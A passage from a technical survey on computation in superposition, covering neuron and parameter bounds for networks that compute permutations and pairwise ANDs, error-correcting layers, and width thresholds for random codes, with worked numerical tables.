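| light and super heavy | heavy input above 1,000 | the overlap of a very large random code and a small one |

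The codes of super-heavy inputs are so large that any two overlap on a constant fraction of the neurons. When two are active together, this overlap would falsely switch on many mixed outputs. The network prevents this with one extra neuron, the cutoff neuron. It has a weight of 1 from every super-heavy input and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 exactly when two of them are active. It then subtracts a large number from every output average in this group, and the next ReLU sets them all to 0. This loses no correct answers, because at most two inputs can be active, which rules out any light input. If the list includes the AND of the two super-heavy inputs, the group for two heavy inputs computes it.

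Super-heavy inputs do not share neurons in the packed input, because unpacking errors could set off the cutoff neuron by mistake. These inputs fit into $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons, since each appears in more than $\sqrt{m'}$ outputs, which limits their number to about $\sqrt{m'}$, and each uses $\log m'$ neurons.

### Exact answers at any depth

With all the groups combined, the network has $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. Each layer has an $n \times n$ matrix, so the network has $O(m' \log^2 m')$ parameters.

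The finished network is deterministic and gives the right answer on every input with at most two active features. To build it, the designer draws the codes at random, tests every pair of inputs, and draws again if any pair fails. Adler and Shavit point out that this takes polynomial time, although a million inputs still require half a trillion tests per draw.

Because their outputs are exact, any number of these networks can also be chained. The clean-up steps return every neuron to 0 or 1 before the next computation starts, so errors cannot build up. Vaintrob and colleagues' earlier construction was limited to a single layer because its errors could accumulate.

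Chaining rounds of ANDs achieves little when at most two inputs can be active. Two active inputs can make at most one AND on the list true, so a second round of ANDs has at most one active input and all its outputs are 0. A chain of permutations, or permutations before and after one round of ANDs, makes full use of the result. Computing deeper logic requires the version of the result that allows more active features.

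### How tight the bounds are

The published statements differ on the number of neurons. The preprint's abstract gives $O(\sqrt{m' \log m'})$, which would match the lower bound. But the theorems in the body prove $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$, and the abstract of *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* in MIT's repository also has the logarithm outside the root. The parameter count agrees with the theorems, since $m' \log^2 m'$ is the square of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$. Shi and colleagues also report a gap of a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ between the upper and lower bounds.

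| | Lower bound | Construction | Gap | Gap at a million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ | $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ | $\sqrt{\log m'}$ | 4.5 |
| Bits of parameters | $m' \log m'$ | $m' \log^2 m'$ | $\log m'$ | 20 |

The comparison assumes that each output has a prescribed position. If the order of the outputs does not matter and the list contains half of all possible pairs, the lower bound is only $\Omega(m')$ bits, and the gap in bits grows to $\log^2 m'$.

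The last column also leaves out constant factors, which are large. For example, the permutation network for a million features with a separate output code needs about 900,000 neurons, almost one per feature, to keep the interference below 1/4 in every neuron for every active pair. This figure is a rough estimate added to the published analysis, and it treats the overlaps between codes as independent.

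A small change to the clean-up steps makes most of these neurons unnecessary. Interference in this network is never negative, so a neuron that should be at 1 never falls below 1. The clean-up can therefore treat all values up to 3/4 as 0. By the same estimate, about 170,000 neurons are then enough, with 28 per feature. This is still about 160 times the minimum width of 1,075 for two layers of 8-bit weights.

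For ten billion features, the estimate gives about 27 million neurons, nearly 200 times the minimum of 141,000. That is more than 350 features per neuron, compared with about six for a million features. The construction therefore shows how the required width grows, to within a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$, but it is little help in estimating how many neurons a network of realistic size needs. The AND networks need several groups of neurons and have to control more kinds of interference, so their constants are presumably even larger.

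It is unclear which of the two bounds is closer to the truth. Adler and Shavit call the interference in the permutation network "precisely the obstruction" to using fewer neurons, but they show this only for the kind of code they use. The lower bound does not account for interference, so a proof that included it might give a higher bound. A better construction might also use fewer neurons.

### The number of bits in each weight

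The construction's bit count in the table's second row is based on the assumption that each parameter takes a constant number of bits. This assumption needs justification, because the decompressor contains fractions such as 1/28 and the network uses products of large matrices.

In the permutation network, the weight from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$ is a sum over the features assigned to $a$ in the old code and to $b$ in the new one. Each feature contributes 1 divided by the number of neurons assigned to it in the old code. Because the clean-up steps tolerate small errors, Adler and Shavit replace all these divisors with a single value of order $\log m'$. Every weight is then a whole number times the same constant, so the network only has to store the whole number.

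Most of these numbers are 0 or very small, and large ones are extremely rare. Adler and Shavit therefore use a code whose length grows with the number. For example, 0 can become "0", 1 can become "10" and 2 can become "110". They state that the average code length is $O(1)$ bits in all their networks, although they leave out the analysis of the individual matrices.

With a million features and 28 of 170,000 neurons per feature, the average count is $10^6 \cdot (28/170{,}000)^2$, or about 0.027. About 97% of the weights are 0, and the average weight takes 1.03 bits. The whole matrix takes about 30 billion bits, compared with a minimum of 18.5 million. An encoding designed for long runs of zeros could reduce this to about 5 billion, still far above the minimum. The construction uses so many bits because each feature is assigned 28 neurons in each code, so moving one feature affects $28 \times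 28 = 784$ weights.

A computer must unpack weights stored in a variable-length code before it can use them. An ordinary number format instead uses the same number of bits for every weight, enough to hold the largest one. Adler and Shavit show that the largest count is $O(\log m')$, so $O(\log \log m')$ bits per weight are enough, which grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice. In the example, the largest of the 29 billion counts is most likely 5, which fits into three bits.

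Weight precision makes a small difference to the theory, because the conversion from bits to neurons was for weights of constant precision. If each weight can have $\log\log m'$ bits, the minimum width falls by a factor of $\sqrt{\log\log m'}$, and the gap in neurons becomes a factor of $\sqrt{\log m' \cdot \log\log m'}$. For a million outputs, this factor is about 9 instead of 4.5.

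## All pairwise ANDs at once, and circuits of many layers

Eight months before Adler and Shavit published their lower bound, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni described a network that seems to use fewer neurons than the bound allows. It computes the AND of every pair of $m$ features in a single layer, a task they named universal AND. It has $m' = m(m-1)/2$ outputs, or about half a trillion for a million features. For that many ordered outputs, the lower bound for two layers of 8-bit weights is about 1.08 million neurons per layer, while a good version of the universal AND network needs fewer than 5,000.

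### Neurons that watch random subsets

Hänni and colleagues give the construction in its later form. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so after the ReLU it is on exactly when at least two features in its subset are active. For example, a neuron that reads features 1, 4 and 7 turns on for 1 and 4 but also for 4 and 7, so its activity alone doesn't identify the pair. But many neurons read both 1 and 4, and all of them are on when both features are active, so the readout for "1 AND 4" is the average activity of those neurons.

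Suppose two of a million features are active, and each of 4,850 neurons reads each feature with probability 0.24. Any two features then share about 279 neurons, and the readout for their AND behaves as follows.

| Active features | Shared neurons that are on | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| both members of the pair | all 279 | 1 |
| one member and an outside feature | about 67 | about 0.24 |
| two outside features | about 16 | about 0.06 |

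These are typical values, and a threshold of 1/2 has to work for every pair on every input. The dangerous case is the middle row, where the readout is the share of the pair's neurons that also read the outside feature. If each neuron reads each feature with probability $p$, a standard bound on random sums (the Chernoff bound) shows that this share reaches 1/2 with probability at most

$$\left[\,1 - p^2\left(1 - 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)\right]^n.$$

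There are about $m^3/2$ ways to choose a pair and an outside feature. At $p = 0.24$ and a million features, the union bound drops below 1 at about 4,830 neurons, so some draw of 4,850 neurons gets all half a trillion ANDs right on all half a trillion inputs. Squaring the number of features only doubles the width, roughly. (This estimate is an addition to the published proofs.)

The published theorem is more general and much looser. It allows any fixed $v$ and requires every readout to be within $\epsilon$ of the true value. Hänni and colleagues set $p = (\log m)^2/\sqrt n$, which gives each pair about $(\log m)^4$ neurons, and derive a width of

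$$O\!\left(\frac{\log^8 m}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

Shi and colleagues point out that $(\log_2 m)^8$ is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features. With $\epsilon = 1/4$ and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives 400 billion neurons, compared with 500 billion for the obvious design with one neuron per pair. Most of this width is slack in the bound, since the largest error term in the proof sketch is of order $(\log m)^2/\sqrt n$ for fixed $v$, which would allow a width of $O(\epsilon^{-2}\log^4 m)$. The theorem establishes that the width grows more slowly than any power of $m$, but the network is not optimized for size.

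### Inputs in superposition

So far every input has had its own coordinate. For inputs that are themselves in superposition, the published widths disagree. The 2024 workshop abstract by Hänni and colleagues gives $\tilde O(m^{2/3})$ neurons, and so do the abstract and first figure of the August 2024 preprint. The theorem in the body of that preprint gives

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt m}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

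Since $m'$ is about $m^2/2$, the width in the theorem grows like $m'^{1/4}$ and the width in the abstract grows like $m'^{1/3}$. For a million features, the theorem's $\sqrt m$ is 1,000 and the abstract's $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000, before logarithmic factors.

The proof sketch for the theorem recovers each input with a linear readout and feeds the results into the neurons from the first construction. It leaves out the tracking of errors, and a rough count leads to the abstract's exponent instead. Each readout is off by about $1/\sqrt n$. A neuron reads about $m/\sqrt n$ of them, and if their signs are random, the errors add up to about

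$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt n}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt m}{n^{3/4}}.$$

To keep this small, $n$ must grow like $m^{2/3}$.

The smaller width is still correct as an upper bound, because the theorem lets the designer choose the input code. The designer can give each feature a pattern made up of exactly the neurons that would have read it. Each coordinate of the stored vector then already equals the number of active features in that neuron's subset, so the layer only has to subtract 1 from every coordinate and apply the ReLU. In the example, 4,850 coordinates hold a million features, which a weighted sum and a threshold can still recover. The same number of neurons then holds all their ANDs. With this code (a simplification of the published proof), packed inputs need no more neurons than separate ones, so even $\sqrt m$ is far more than necessary.

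A layer in the middle of a network has to use whatever code the previous layer produced, so the designer may not be able to choose the code. But another result by Hänni and colleagues suggests that a special code isn't needed.

### A layer nobody designed

Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer with random weights also makes every pairwise AND readable. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, the layer has no bias, and its width is $\tilde\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)$ for separate inputs.

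To read the AND of features 1 and 2, we split the neurons into those whose weights for the two features have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. The readout is the average activity of the first group minus that of the second, multiplied by a constant. If only features 1 and 2 are active, the two weights reinforce each other in same-sign neurons and partly cancel in opposite-sign neurons. With weights of standard deviation 1, the average activity after the ReLU is about 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. If feature 2 is inactive, the sign of its weight doesn't affect any neuron's activity, so the two groups have about the same average and the readout is close to 0.

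They extend this to inputs in superposition. For any number of features $m$ polynomial in $n$, such as $n^{10}$, they state that a layer of width $n$ can make all the ANDs readable with an error of about $1/\sqrt n$. This result allows a width of $m^{1/10}$, or any other fixed positive power of $m$, once $m$ is large enough.

Small networks learn something similar in training. For *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks with 100 separate inputs and typically 1,000 ReLU neurons, followed by a trained readout for every pair. Unlike in the sparse construction, every neuron read every input. It gave each input one of two weights, such as 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. The learned readout for a pair adds the neurons that have the same weight for both members and subtracts the neurons that have different weights, which is the sign rule for random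 layers. Training did not give each pair its own neuron even when there were enough neurons to do so. Newgas estimates that the dense arrangement gives smaller errors when few inputs are active.

Hänni and colleagues warn that if a probe (a readout fitted by an outside observer) detects the AND of two features in a trained network, the network may never use that AND, since random weights would have made it readable anyway. They suggest that this could explain why probes had read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models.

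### Why the lower bound survives

The readouts, not the random layer, contain all the information about which AND should be output 1 and which should be output 2. Each AND has its own list of $n$ readout weights, so the example has $5 \times 10^{11}$ lists of 4,850 weights, or about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ weights in total, none of which count toward the layer's width.

The lower bound, by contrast, covers every order of the outputs with fixed readouts, and it is zero for a single function such as universal AND. The outputs of universal AND also have fixed patterns. For example, "1 AND 4" always appears on the neurons that read both 1 and 4. When comparing the published widths, Shi and colleagues note this difference between one fixed task and an arbitrary ordered instance, and add that a fair comparison must also count the resources used for encoding and readout.

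If someone wanted the half-trillion ANDs in an arbitrary order, the readouts would have to hold almost all of the information about that order. Specifying the order takes about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ bits. The layer has 4,850 weights for each of a million inputs, which at 8 bits each comes to $3.9 \times 10^{10}$ bits, less than 1/400 of what the order requires. The weights therefore have too few possible settings to produce every order while the readouts stay fixed. But the layer can stay the same for every order if the readouts may be renumbered, as with permutations.

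This also explains how two statements in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* can both be true. Adler and Shavit write that their bound on bits holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. They also write that an algorithm by Vaintrob and colleagues, who kept inputs and outputs separate, outperforms their lower bound, but that statement is about the number of neurons.

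With separate inputs and outputs, a single hidden layer has $nm$ weights on the way in and $nm'$ on the way out. Suppose all of them count and may vary with the instance. For the ordered version of the task, they must hold at least $B$ bits, which requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{B}{b\,(m + m')} \approx \frac{1.9 \times 10^{13}}{8 \times 5 \times 10^{11}} \approx 4.7,$$

or five neurons at $b = 8$ bits per weight. The bit bound is fully in force here, but it hardly restricts the number of neurons, because the readout matrix grows with the number of outputs instead of being $n \times n$. If the ANDs had to appear in any prescribed order, packed into $n$ coordinates in a fixed code, all the matrices would be square again and the minimum would return to 1.08 million. That is more than one neuron for each of the million inputs.

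Newgas gives the same reason for the narrow networks in *Compressed Computation*, noting that they have plenty of parameters and lack only neurons. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the layer that computes has 100,000 weights, and the readout has 10 million because it has an output for each ordered pair of inputs.

Universal AND shows how many logical combinations a narrow layer can make available. A later layer of the same width can't extract them all separately, but it can use weighted sums of them. This raises the question of how much logic a chain of such layers can carry out.

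### From one layer to a circuit

A Boolean circuit is a sequence of layers of logic gates. In the version used by Hänni and colleagues, each layer has $m$ gates, and each gate combines at most two values from the previous layer. A neural network emulates the circuit if its layers represent the gates' outputs in superposition and every output can be read to within a small error.

The circuit has to be sparse, meaning that at most $v$ gates in any layer output 1. This rules out, for example, a layer in which thousands of gates each compute the NOT of an inactive feature, because all of those gates would output 1.

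A shallow circuit fits into a single layer of neurons. After $L$ layers of gates, an output depends on at most $2^L$ inputs and equals a weighted sum of ANDs of those inputs. Changing the bias from −1 to $-(k-1)$ makes the neurons respond to $k$ active inputs instead of two, so a separate group of neurons can compute the ANDs of each size. Hänni and colleagues give a width of $\tilde O(\sqrt m)$ for a circuit of fixed depth, but the width grows exponentially with the depth. Five layers of gates require 31 groups of neurons, for ANDs of 2 to 32 inputs. Each neuron must also connect to a larger share of the features as $k$ grows, or no neuron would receive all $k$ inputs of an AND.

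Deep circuits therefore need several layers of neurons, and the readout errors of one layer become input errors for the next. Hänni and colleagues first argue that it isn't enough for a threshold to separate active from inactive features. In their example, the input is a point in a square, and each of the two features is active when the corresponding coordinate is positive. A straight line separates active from inactive for each feature, but some points lie arbitrarily close to the line. A ReLU layer with finite weights can't turn arbitrarily small differences into clear ones, so no such layer makes the AND of the two features readable to within a small fixed error. (The paper makes the stronger claim that no such layer even lets a threshold separate the AND, which is wrong for this example because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ equals the smaller of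 the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both are.) Each readout therefore needs a margin, and the network has to restore this margin before errors can build up.

Their solution is to alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. They state that a network with $2L$ layers and width

$$n = \tilde O\!\left(m^{2/3} v^2\right)$$

can emulate any sparse circuit with $m$ gates per layer and $L$ layers, where $L$ may be any polynomial in $m$. Turned around, a network of width $n$ can emulate circuits of width about $n^{3/2}$ when $v$ is fixed.

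The theorem excludes a negligible share of the inputs, meaning a share that eventually falls below $1/m^c$ for every $c$ as $m$ grows. When $v$ is fixed, there are only about $m^v$ possible inputs, so even a single failure would be a share of about $1/m^v$, which is not negligible. The theorem therefore excludes no inputs once $m$ is large enough. The exclusion matters if $v$ grows with $m$. The theorem's proof is a sketch, which is a better reason for caution. Shi and colleagues describe the supporting material as a draft, although the appendix contains longer proofs for the two kinds of layers.

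Adler and Shavit's networks handle nearly $n^2$ features per layer. Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, a width of $n = 4{,}096$ would correspond to about 262,000 features at $n^{3/2}$ and about 16.8 million at $n^2$. No method that works for all circuits can have an exponent above 2 if the depth and precision are fixed and the codes don't depend on the circuit. The lower bound for permutations applies here because a permutation is a circuit with one layer of gates that copy their inputs.

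Hänni and colleagues had reached the same exponent without a proof. In an appendix, they estimate that a layer can hold and compute with about $n^2$ features, and they call this the information-theoretic limit. Shi and colleagues warn against treating the estimate as a theorem.

### How the correction layer works

The exponent 3/2 comes from the layer that corrects errors. It receives a packed vector in which every feature is readable with an error of at most some $\epsilon$, and it returns a cleaner vector in three steps:

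1. It reads every feature linearly, errors included.
2. It writes the results into a new random code, in which each feature has about $\sqrt{n/v}$ neurons, each with a random sign.
3. It rounds the total on each coordinate to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

The designer merges the first two steps into one matrix in advance, as in Adler and Shavit's permutation network. The rounding function is a staircase built from eight ReLUs per coordinate. Without errors, the totals would be whole numbers, because each active feature adds +1 or −1 to its neurons. The staircase restores these exact numbers if the errors on a coordinate add up to less than 1/3.

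Take $v$ as fixed and ignore logarithms. Each neuron belongs to about $m/\sqrt n$ features in the new code. Their errors have random signs, so the total is about

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt n}}.$$

When $\epsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, this is $\sqrt m/n^{3/4}$, the same expression as in the rough count for packed inputs. It stays below 1/3 as long as $m$ is at most of order $n^{3/2}$.

After rounding, the main remaining errors come from active features that share neurons, and the new readouts are again accurate to about $1/\sqrt n$. The next AND layer can then start from a clean vector. Hänni and colleagues mention what they call weak evidence that trained networks also correct errors. In the small language model GPT-2, slightly shifting a layer's activations barely changes the output.

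### Two explanations for the gap

In 2026, two works offered different views of why the published results differ. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* sets the $n^{3/2}$ of approximate linear readout against the nearly quadratic capacity of networks that apply a threshold after each stage. The paper distinguishes recovering the features' values from recovering only which features are active. When features outnumber dimensions, linear readouts can't get all the values exactly right. If each readout responds to its own feature with strength 1, its typical response to another feature, measured as a root mean square over all pairs, is at least

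$$\sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}},$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt n$ when $m$ is much larger than $n$. A threshold can still recover the set of active features without any mistakes. On this view, a network that passes on approximate values has to carry the error along, and a network that thresholds gets rid of it.

Shi and colleagues object that the exactness of the readout can't by itself explain the different rates. If a linear readout of a yes-or-no feature is always within some $\epsilon < 1/2$ of the true value, thresholding it at 1/2 gives the exact value. They point to other differences between the results, including the set of tasks, the inputs covered, the number of active features and the depth.

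The objection is convincing, and the design of the correction layer strengthens it. Hänni and colleagues' network rounds every coordinate after each AND layer, much as Adler and Shavit's network returns every neuron to 0 or 1. Both networks also use approximate linear readouts between these steps. Since both have a nonlinear clean-up, it can't explain the difference between $n^{3/2}$ and $n^2$.

A rough calculation, which is not in any of these papers, points to the number of neurons per feature instead. Call this number $d$. In a random code with signs, the typical false reading is about $1/\sqrt n$ whatever $d$ is. But each neuron belongs to about $md/n$ features and adds up their false readings, so the interference on a neuron is about

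$$\sqrt{\frac{md}{n}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt{md}}{n}.$$

This stays small as long as $m$ is at most of order $n^2/d$. With $d = \sqrt n$, as in the correction layer, the limit is $n^{3/2}$. With $d$ of order $\log m$, as in Adler and Shavit's networks, it is nearly $n^2$. (Their codes have no signs, so interference adds up instead of cancelling and the limit becomes $n^2/d^2$, which differs only by a logarithm.)

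The earlier example of a million features on 170,000 neurons shows the difference in numbers.

| | 28 neurons per feature | 412 neurons per feature ($\sqrt n$) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of a false reading | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Neurons that two features share, on average | 0.005 | 1 |
| False reading from one shared neuron | 1/28 | 1/412 |
| Features that add to each neuron | 165 | 2,424 |
| Interference on a neuron, with random signs | 0.03 | 0.12 |

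Both codes come close to the minimum of 0.0022 given by the formula in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. But with 28 neurons per feature, more than 99% of the false readings are exactly 0, and the rest are large.

This also explains why Hänni and colleagues would choose the longer patterns. Their proof carries only the largest possible readout error from layer to layer. For the short patterns, that error is at least 1/28. If all 165 readings on a neuron could be that large, they would add up to about 0.46, which is too much for the rounding step. With 412 neurons per feature, the same worst-case reasoning gives 0.12 (ignoring features that share several neurons). In general, the worst-case total is lowest when $d$ is about $\sqrt n$, and $n^{3/2}$ is the best limit this reasoning can give. Adler and Shavit instead use the actual overlaps in the code, most of which are zero.

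If this calculation is right, the exponent 3/2 comes from how the proof tracks errors, and circuits of width close to $n^2$ should be possible for fixed $v$. Adler and Shavit's extension to more active features supports this, since it multiplies the width by a factor of only order $\log m$ when $v$ is fixed. But that factor also grows exponentially with $v$, while the width in Hänni and colleagues' theorem grows only like $v^2$. Their theorem may therefore still give the narrower network when many features are active, despite its smaller exponent.

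## Exact width thresholds for one layer reading a random code

Counting instances gives no lower bound for a single fixed function, such as every pairwise AND in a standard order. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this pairwise AND function in *The Ball and the Box: Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* and derived lower bounds from interference, as Garg and colleagues had done for storage. For one kind of layer, they found the required dimension, including the constant factor, so that a layer slightly above this threshold works and one slightly below it fails.

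### The model

Each of the $m$ features gets a random direction in $n$ dimensions. Its coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, so its length is close to 1. Exactly $v$ features are active, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the code. The stored vector is the sum of the active directions. In this section, $n$ counts only the coordinates of that vector.

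Each pair of features has its own threshold unit. The unit for features $i$ and $j$ computes a score, the dot product of the stored vector with the sum of the two features' directions, and outputs 1 if the score exceeds a bias $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. This score is the readout of $i$ plus the readout of $j$. Without interference, it would equal the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), and any $\theta$ between 1 and 2 would compute the AND. The obvious choice is the midpoint, $3/2$.

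Interference adds an error of typical size $\sqrt{v/n}$ to each readout. With $v = 10$ active features and $n = 2{,}000$ dimensions, this is about 0.07, which is small compared with the margin of 1/2. But a million features have half a trillion pairs, and some of those pairs will, by chance, interfere much more than is typical.

| Active members of the pair | Number of pairs | Score without interference | Room for error at $\theta = 3/2$ |
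|---|---|---|---|
| both | 45 | 2 | 1/2 |
| one | about 10 million | 1 | 1/2 |
| none | about 500 billion | 0 | 3/2 |

At the midpoint, the ten million pairs with one active member determine the threshold. Pairs with no active member are far more numerous, but they have three times as much margin and almost never fail. The always-0 network, which is nearly perfect on short lists of ANDs, fails here because it gets 45 outputs wrong on every input.

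### Expected errors and reliability

Let $X$ be the number of wrong outputs for a random code and a random input. Li and colleagues consider two goals as $v$ and $m$ grow. The first is that the expected value of $X$ tends to 0. The second, which they call reliability, is that the probability of $X = 0$ tends to 1. A layer that meets the first goal is also reliable, but a reliable layer can have a huge expected number of errors if a few draws produce very many.

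Shared features make this happen. Take a million features, ten of them active, and 2,579 dimensions (the reason for this number will become clear below). The standard deviation of a readout error is then about 0.062. A pair with one active member fails at the midpoint when its two errors add up to more than 1/2, or about 8 standard deviations. The least unlikely way for this to happen is for each error to be about 4 standard deviations. One of the ten active features has an error that large only about once in 3,400 draws. But about 30 of the million inactive features have one on every draw, and each of those 30 forms a pair with the unlucky active feature. So the rare bad draw has about 30 wrong outputs at once, while nearly all other draws have none. (This worked example is an addition to the paper.)

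Reliability is the right measure if a single wrong output spoils the whole result, because a draw with 30 errors is then no worse than a draw with one. If each wrong output does additional harm, the better measure is the expected number of errors.

### The ball and the box

We can picture the difference between the two goals by plotting each pair with one active member as a point in a plane. The horizontal coordinate is the error in the active member's readout, and the vertical coordinate is the error in the inactive member's readout, both in standard deviations. A pair fails if its coordinates add up to more than a certain amount, so the failures are the points beyond a diagonal line. More dimensions make the errors smaller relative to the margin, which moves the line further out.

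To compute an expected number of errors, one adds up the failure probabilities of the individual pairs. The sum does not depend on which pairs share features, so it is the same as if every pair had its own independent point. With $v(m-v)$ independent points, the cloud fills a disc of radius

$$\sqrt{2 \ln\big(v(m-v)\big)},$$

which is about 5.68 in the example. This disc is the ball of the title. The expected number of errors becomes small once the line is clear of it.

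The actual points are not independent. There are only $v$ different horizontal coordinates and $m - v$ different vertical ones, and every combination occurs, so the points form a grid. The largest of many independent normal errors is close to a predictable level, which is

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{2 \ln v} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_0 = \sqrt{2\ln(m-v)}$$

for the active and the inactive features. These are about 2.15 and 5.26 in the example. The grid therefore fills a rectangle that extends 2.15 to each side and 5.26 up and down. This is the box, and the layer is reliable once the line is clear of its corner.

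At the corner, the coordinates add up to 7.40. On the edge of the disc, their sum peaks at 8.03, where both are about 4. That point lies far outside the box, because an active feature with an error of 4 appears only on the rare bad draws. The required dimension grows with the square of these sums, so keeping the expected number of errors low takes about 18% more dimensions than reliability does in this example, and twice as many when inactive features vastly outnumber active ones.

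If no two pairs share a feature, the points are independent and the advantage disappears. Li and colleagues also worked out an intermediate case, in which each active feature has $D$ inactive partners that belong to it alone. Sharing reduces the width these pairs require only when $D$ is larger than $v$. For a sparse list of ANDs, where each feature has only a few partners, the box would therefore require no less width than the ball.

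### Four thresholds

The midpoint is a poor choice of bias. Pairs with one active member far outnumber pairs with two, and they include the most extreme inactive features, so they need a wider margin. Raising $\theta$ widens that margin but narrows the margin for the true ANDs.

For reliability, the best bias follows from two conditions. The worst pair with one active member combines the largest error among the active features with the largest among the inactive ones. The worst true AND combines the two lowest readouts among the active features. To leading order,

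$$\theta - 1 \ge (\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)\sqrt{v/n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 - \theta \ge 2\lambda_1\sqrt{v/n}.$$

The left sides add up to 1, so a suitable $\theta$ exists exactly when $n \ge v(3\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$. In the example, the best bias at the threshold is about 1.63. The same reasoning with the ball in place of the box gives the threshold for expected errors. The table shows all four results and their values for ten active features out of a million.

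| Goal | Bias | Threshold for $n$ | Limit when $\ln v$ is small beside $\ln m$ | $m = 10^6$, $v = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected errors tend to 0 | 3/2 | $8v(\lambda_1^2+\lambda_0^2)$ | $16\,v\ln m$ | 2,579 |
| reliability | 3/2 | $4v(\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$ | $8\,v\ln m$ | 2,192 |
| expected errors tend to 0 | best | $2v\big(\sqrt2\,\lambda_1+\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_0^2}\big)^2$ | $4\,v\ln m$ | 1,518 |
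| reliability | best | $v(3\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$ | $2\,v\ln m$ | 1,368 |

The simple constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 are badly misleading at ordinary sizes. In the example, $2v \ln m$ is only 276, a fifth of the value from the full formula. The gap arises because $\lambda_1$ contains the square root of $\ln v$, which stays significant even when $\ln v$ is much smaller than $\ln m$. With ten active features, $m$ would need about 3,800 digits before the last formula came within 10% of its limit. The highest threshold in the example is 1.9 times the lowest, not 8 times as the constants suggest. When $\ln v$ is nearly as large as $\ln m$, all four thresholds merge at $32\,v \ln v$.

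Even the values from the full formulas are rough here, because the theorems describe the limit in which $v$ and $m/v$ both grow without bound, and $v$ is only ten. The largest of ten normal errors is typically about 1.5, rather than 2.15. For finite sizes, Li and colleagues replace $\lambda_1$ by the level that a normal variable exceeds with probability $1/v$, and treat $\lambda_0$ in the same way. This lowers the two reliability thresholds in the example from 2,192 to about 1,457 and from 1,368 to about 739. These lower thresholds, however, mark the centre of a gradual transition, where the limiting formulas predict that the layer is fully correct on only about 30% of draws with the midpoint bias and 15% with the adjusted one.

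Reading features takes fewer dimensions than reading their ANDs. If each feature has one threshold unit, both goals have the threshold $v(\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$, or about 548 dimensions in the example. A unit for a single feature only has to separate the lowest active readout from the highest inactive one, whereas the units for ANDs must work despite three extreme active errors as well as an inactive one. The threshold for single features also complements a result by Vompa, who showed that order $v \log m$ dimensions are enough to read one fixed active set. For a normal random code, units that use only their own feature's direction need at least that order of dimensions to keep the expected number of errors low.

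### Simulations with up to $1024^{64}$ features

Li and colleagues tested the formulas without constructing a code. In their model, once the length of the stored vector is known, the readouts behave exactly like independent normal variables, apart from a common scale and a small shared shift among the active ones. Whether all outputs are right depends only on the few highest and lowest readouts in each group. A computer can draw those directly, so the amount of computation does not depend on $m$ or $n$. At small sizes, such as 8 active features out of 40 in 100 dimensions, the shortcut closely matched simulations with a complete code.

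Each setting had 4,096 independent draws. The expected number of errors was computed by numerical integration, because a sample can easily miss the rare draws that contribute most to it. In one setting, the sample average was 0.063 errors per draw, with a standard error of 0.011, while the true value was 0.327.

The next table shows the midpoint bias with 1,024 active features. Widths are relative to the finite-size reliability threshold, which is roughly 421,000 dimensions for $1024^4$ (about a trillion) features.

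| Relative width | All outputs right, $m = 1024^4$ | Expected errors | All outputs right, $m = 1024^{64}$ | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 5,810 | 0% | $2.0 \times 10^{89}$ |
| 1.0 | 29.5% | 422 | 34.0% | $4.5 \times 10^{77}$ |
| 1.1 | 77.9% | 30.9 | 99.9% | $1.0 \times 10^{66}$ |
| 1.2 | 95.8% | 2.26 | 100% | $2.3 \times 10^{54}$ |
| 1.5 | 99.98% | 0.0009 | 100% | $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ |

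With a trillion features and a relative width of 1.2, about 4% of draws contain a wrong output. Since the average over all draws is 2.26 wrong outputs, a failed draw must have around 50 on average. The case with $1024^{64}$ features has no practical meaning, but it separates the two goals completely. At a relative width of 1.5, all 4,096 draws were error-free, although the expected number of errors per draw was $2.8 \times 10^{19}$. There are about $10^{385}$ outputs, so failures too rare to appear in any sample can still dominate the average.

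Adjusting the bias mattered a great deal. At 369,072 dimensions, with 1,024 of the trillion features active, the bias designed for reliability gave a fully correct result on 3,984 of 4,096 draws. The bias designed for expected errors succeeded on 3,912 draws, and the midpoint bias on 2. Choosing a separate bias for each draw, after looking at its readouts, added little. For four types of gate (the AND of two or three features, the OR of two and the majority of three), it reached a 50% success rate with 2% to 7% fewer dimensions than the fixed rule.

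The predicted thresholds held for all four gates. With 1,024 active features and the adjusted bias, the success rate was at most 3.8% at nine tenths of the predicted width and between 83% and 98% at 1.2 times that width. The transition sharpens slowly as the number of active features grows. For pairwise ANDs, reaching 99% success takes 2.2 times the central width with 64 active features, 1.54 times with 1,024, and 1.22 times with about a million. These experiments are good tests of the approximations in the theorems, but they can't show whether trained networks have codes like this one, because the model generates the data.

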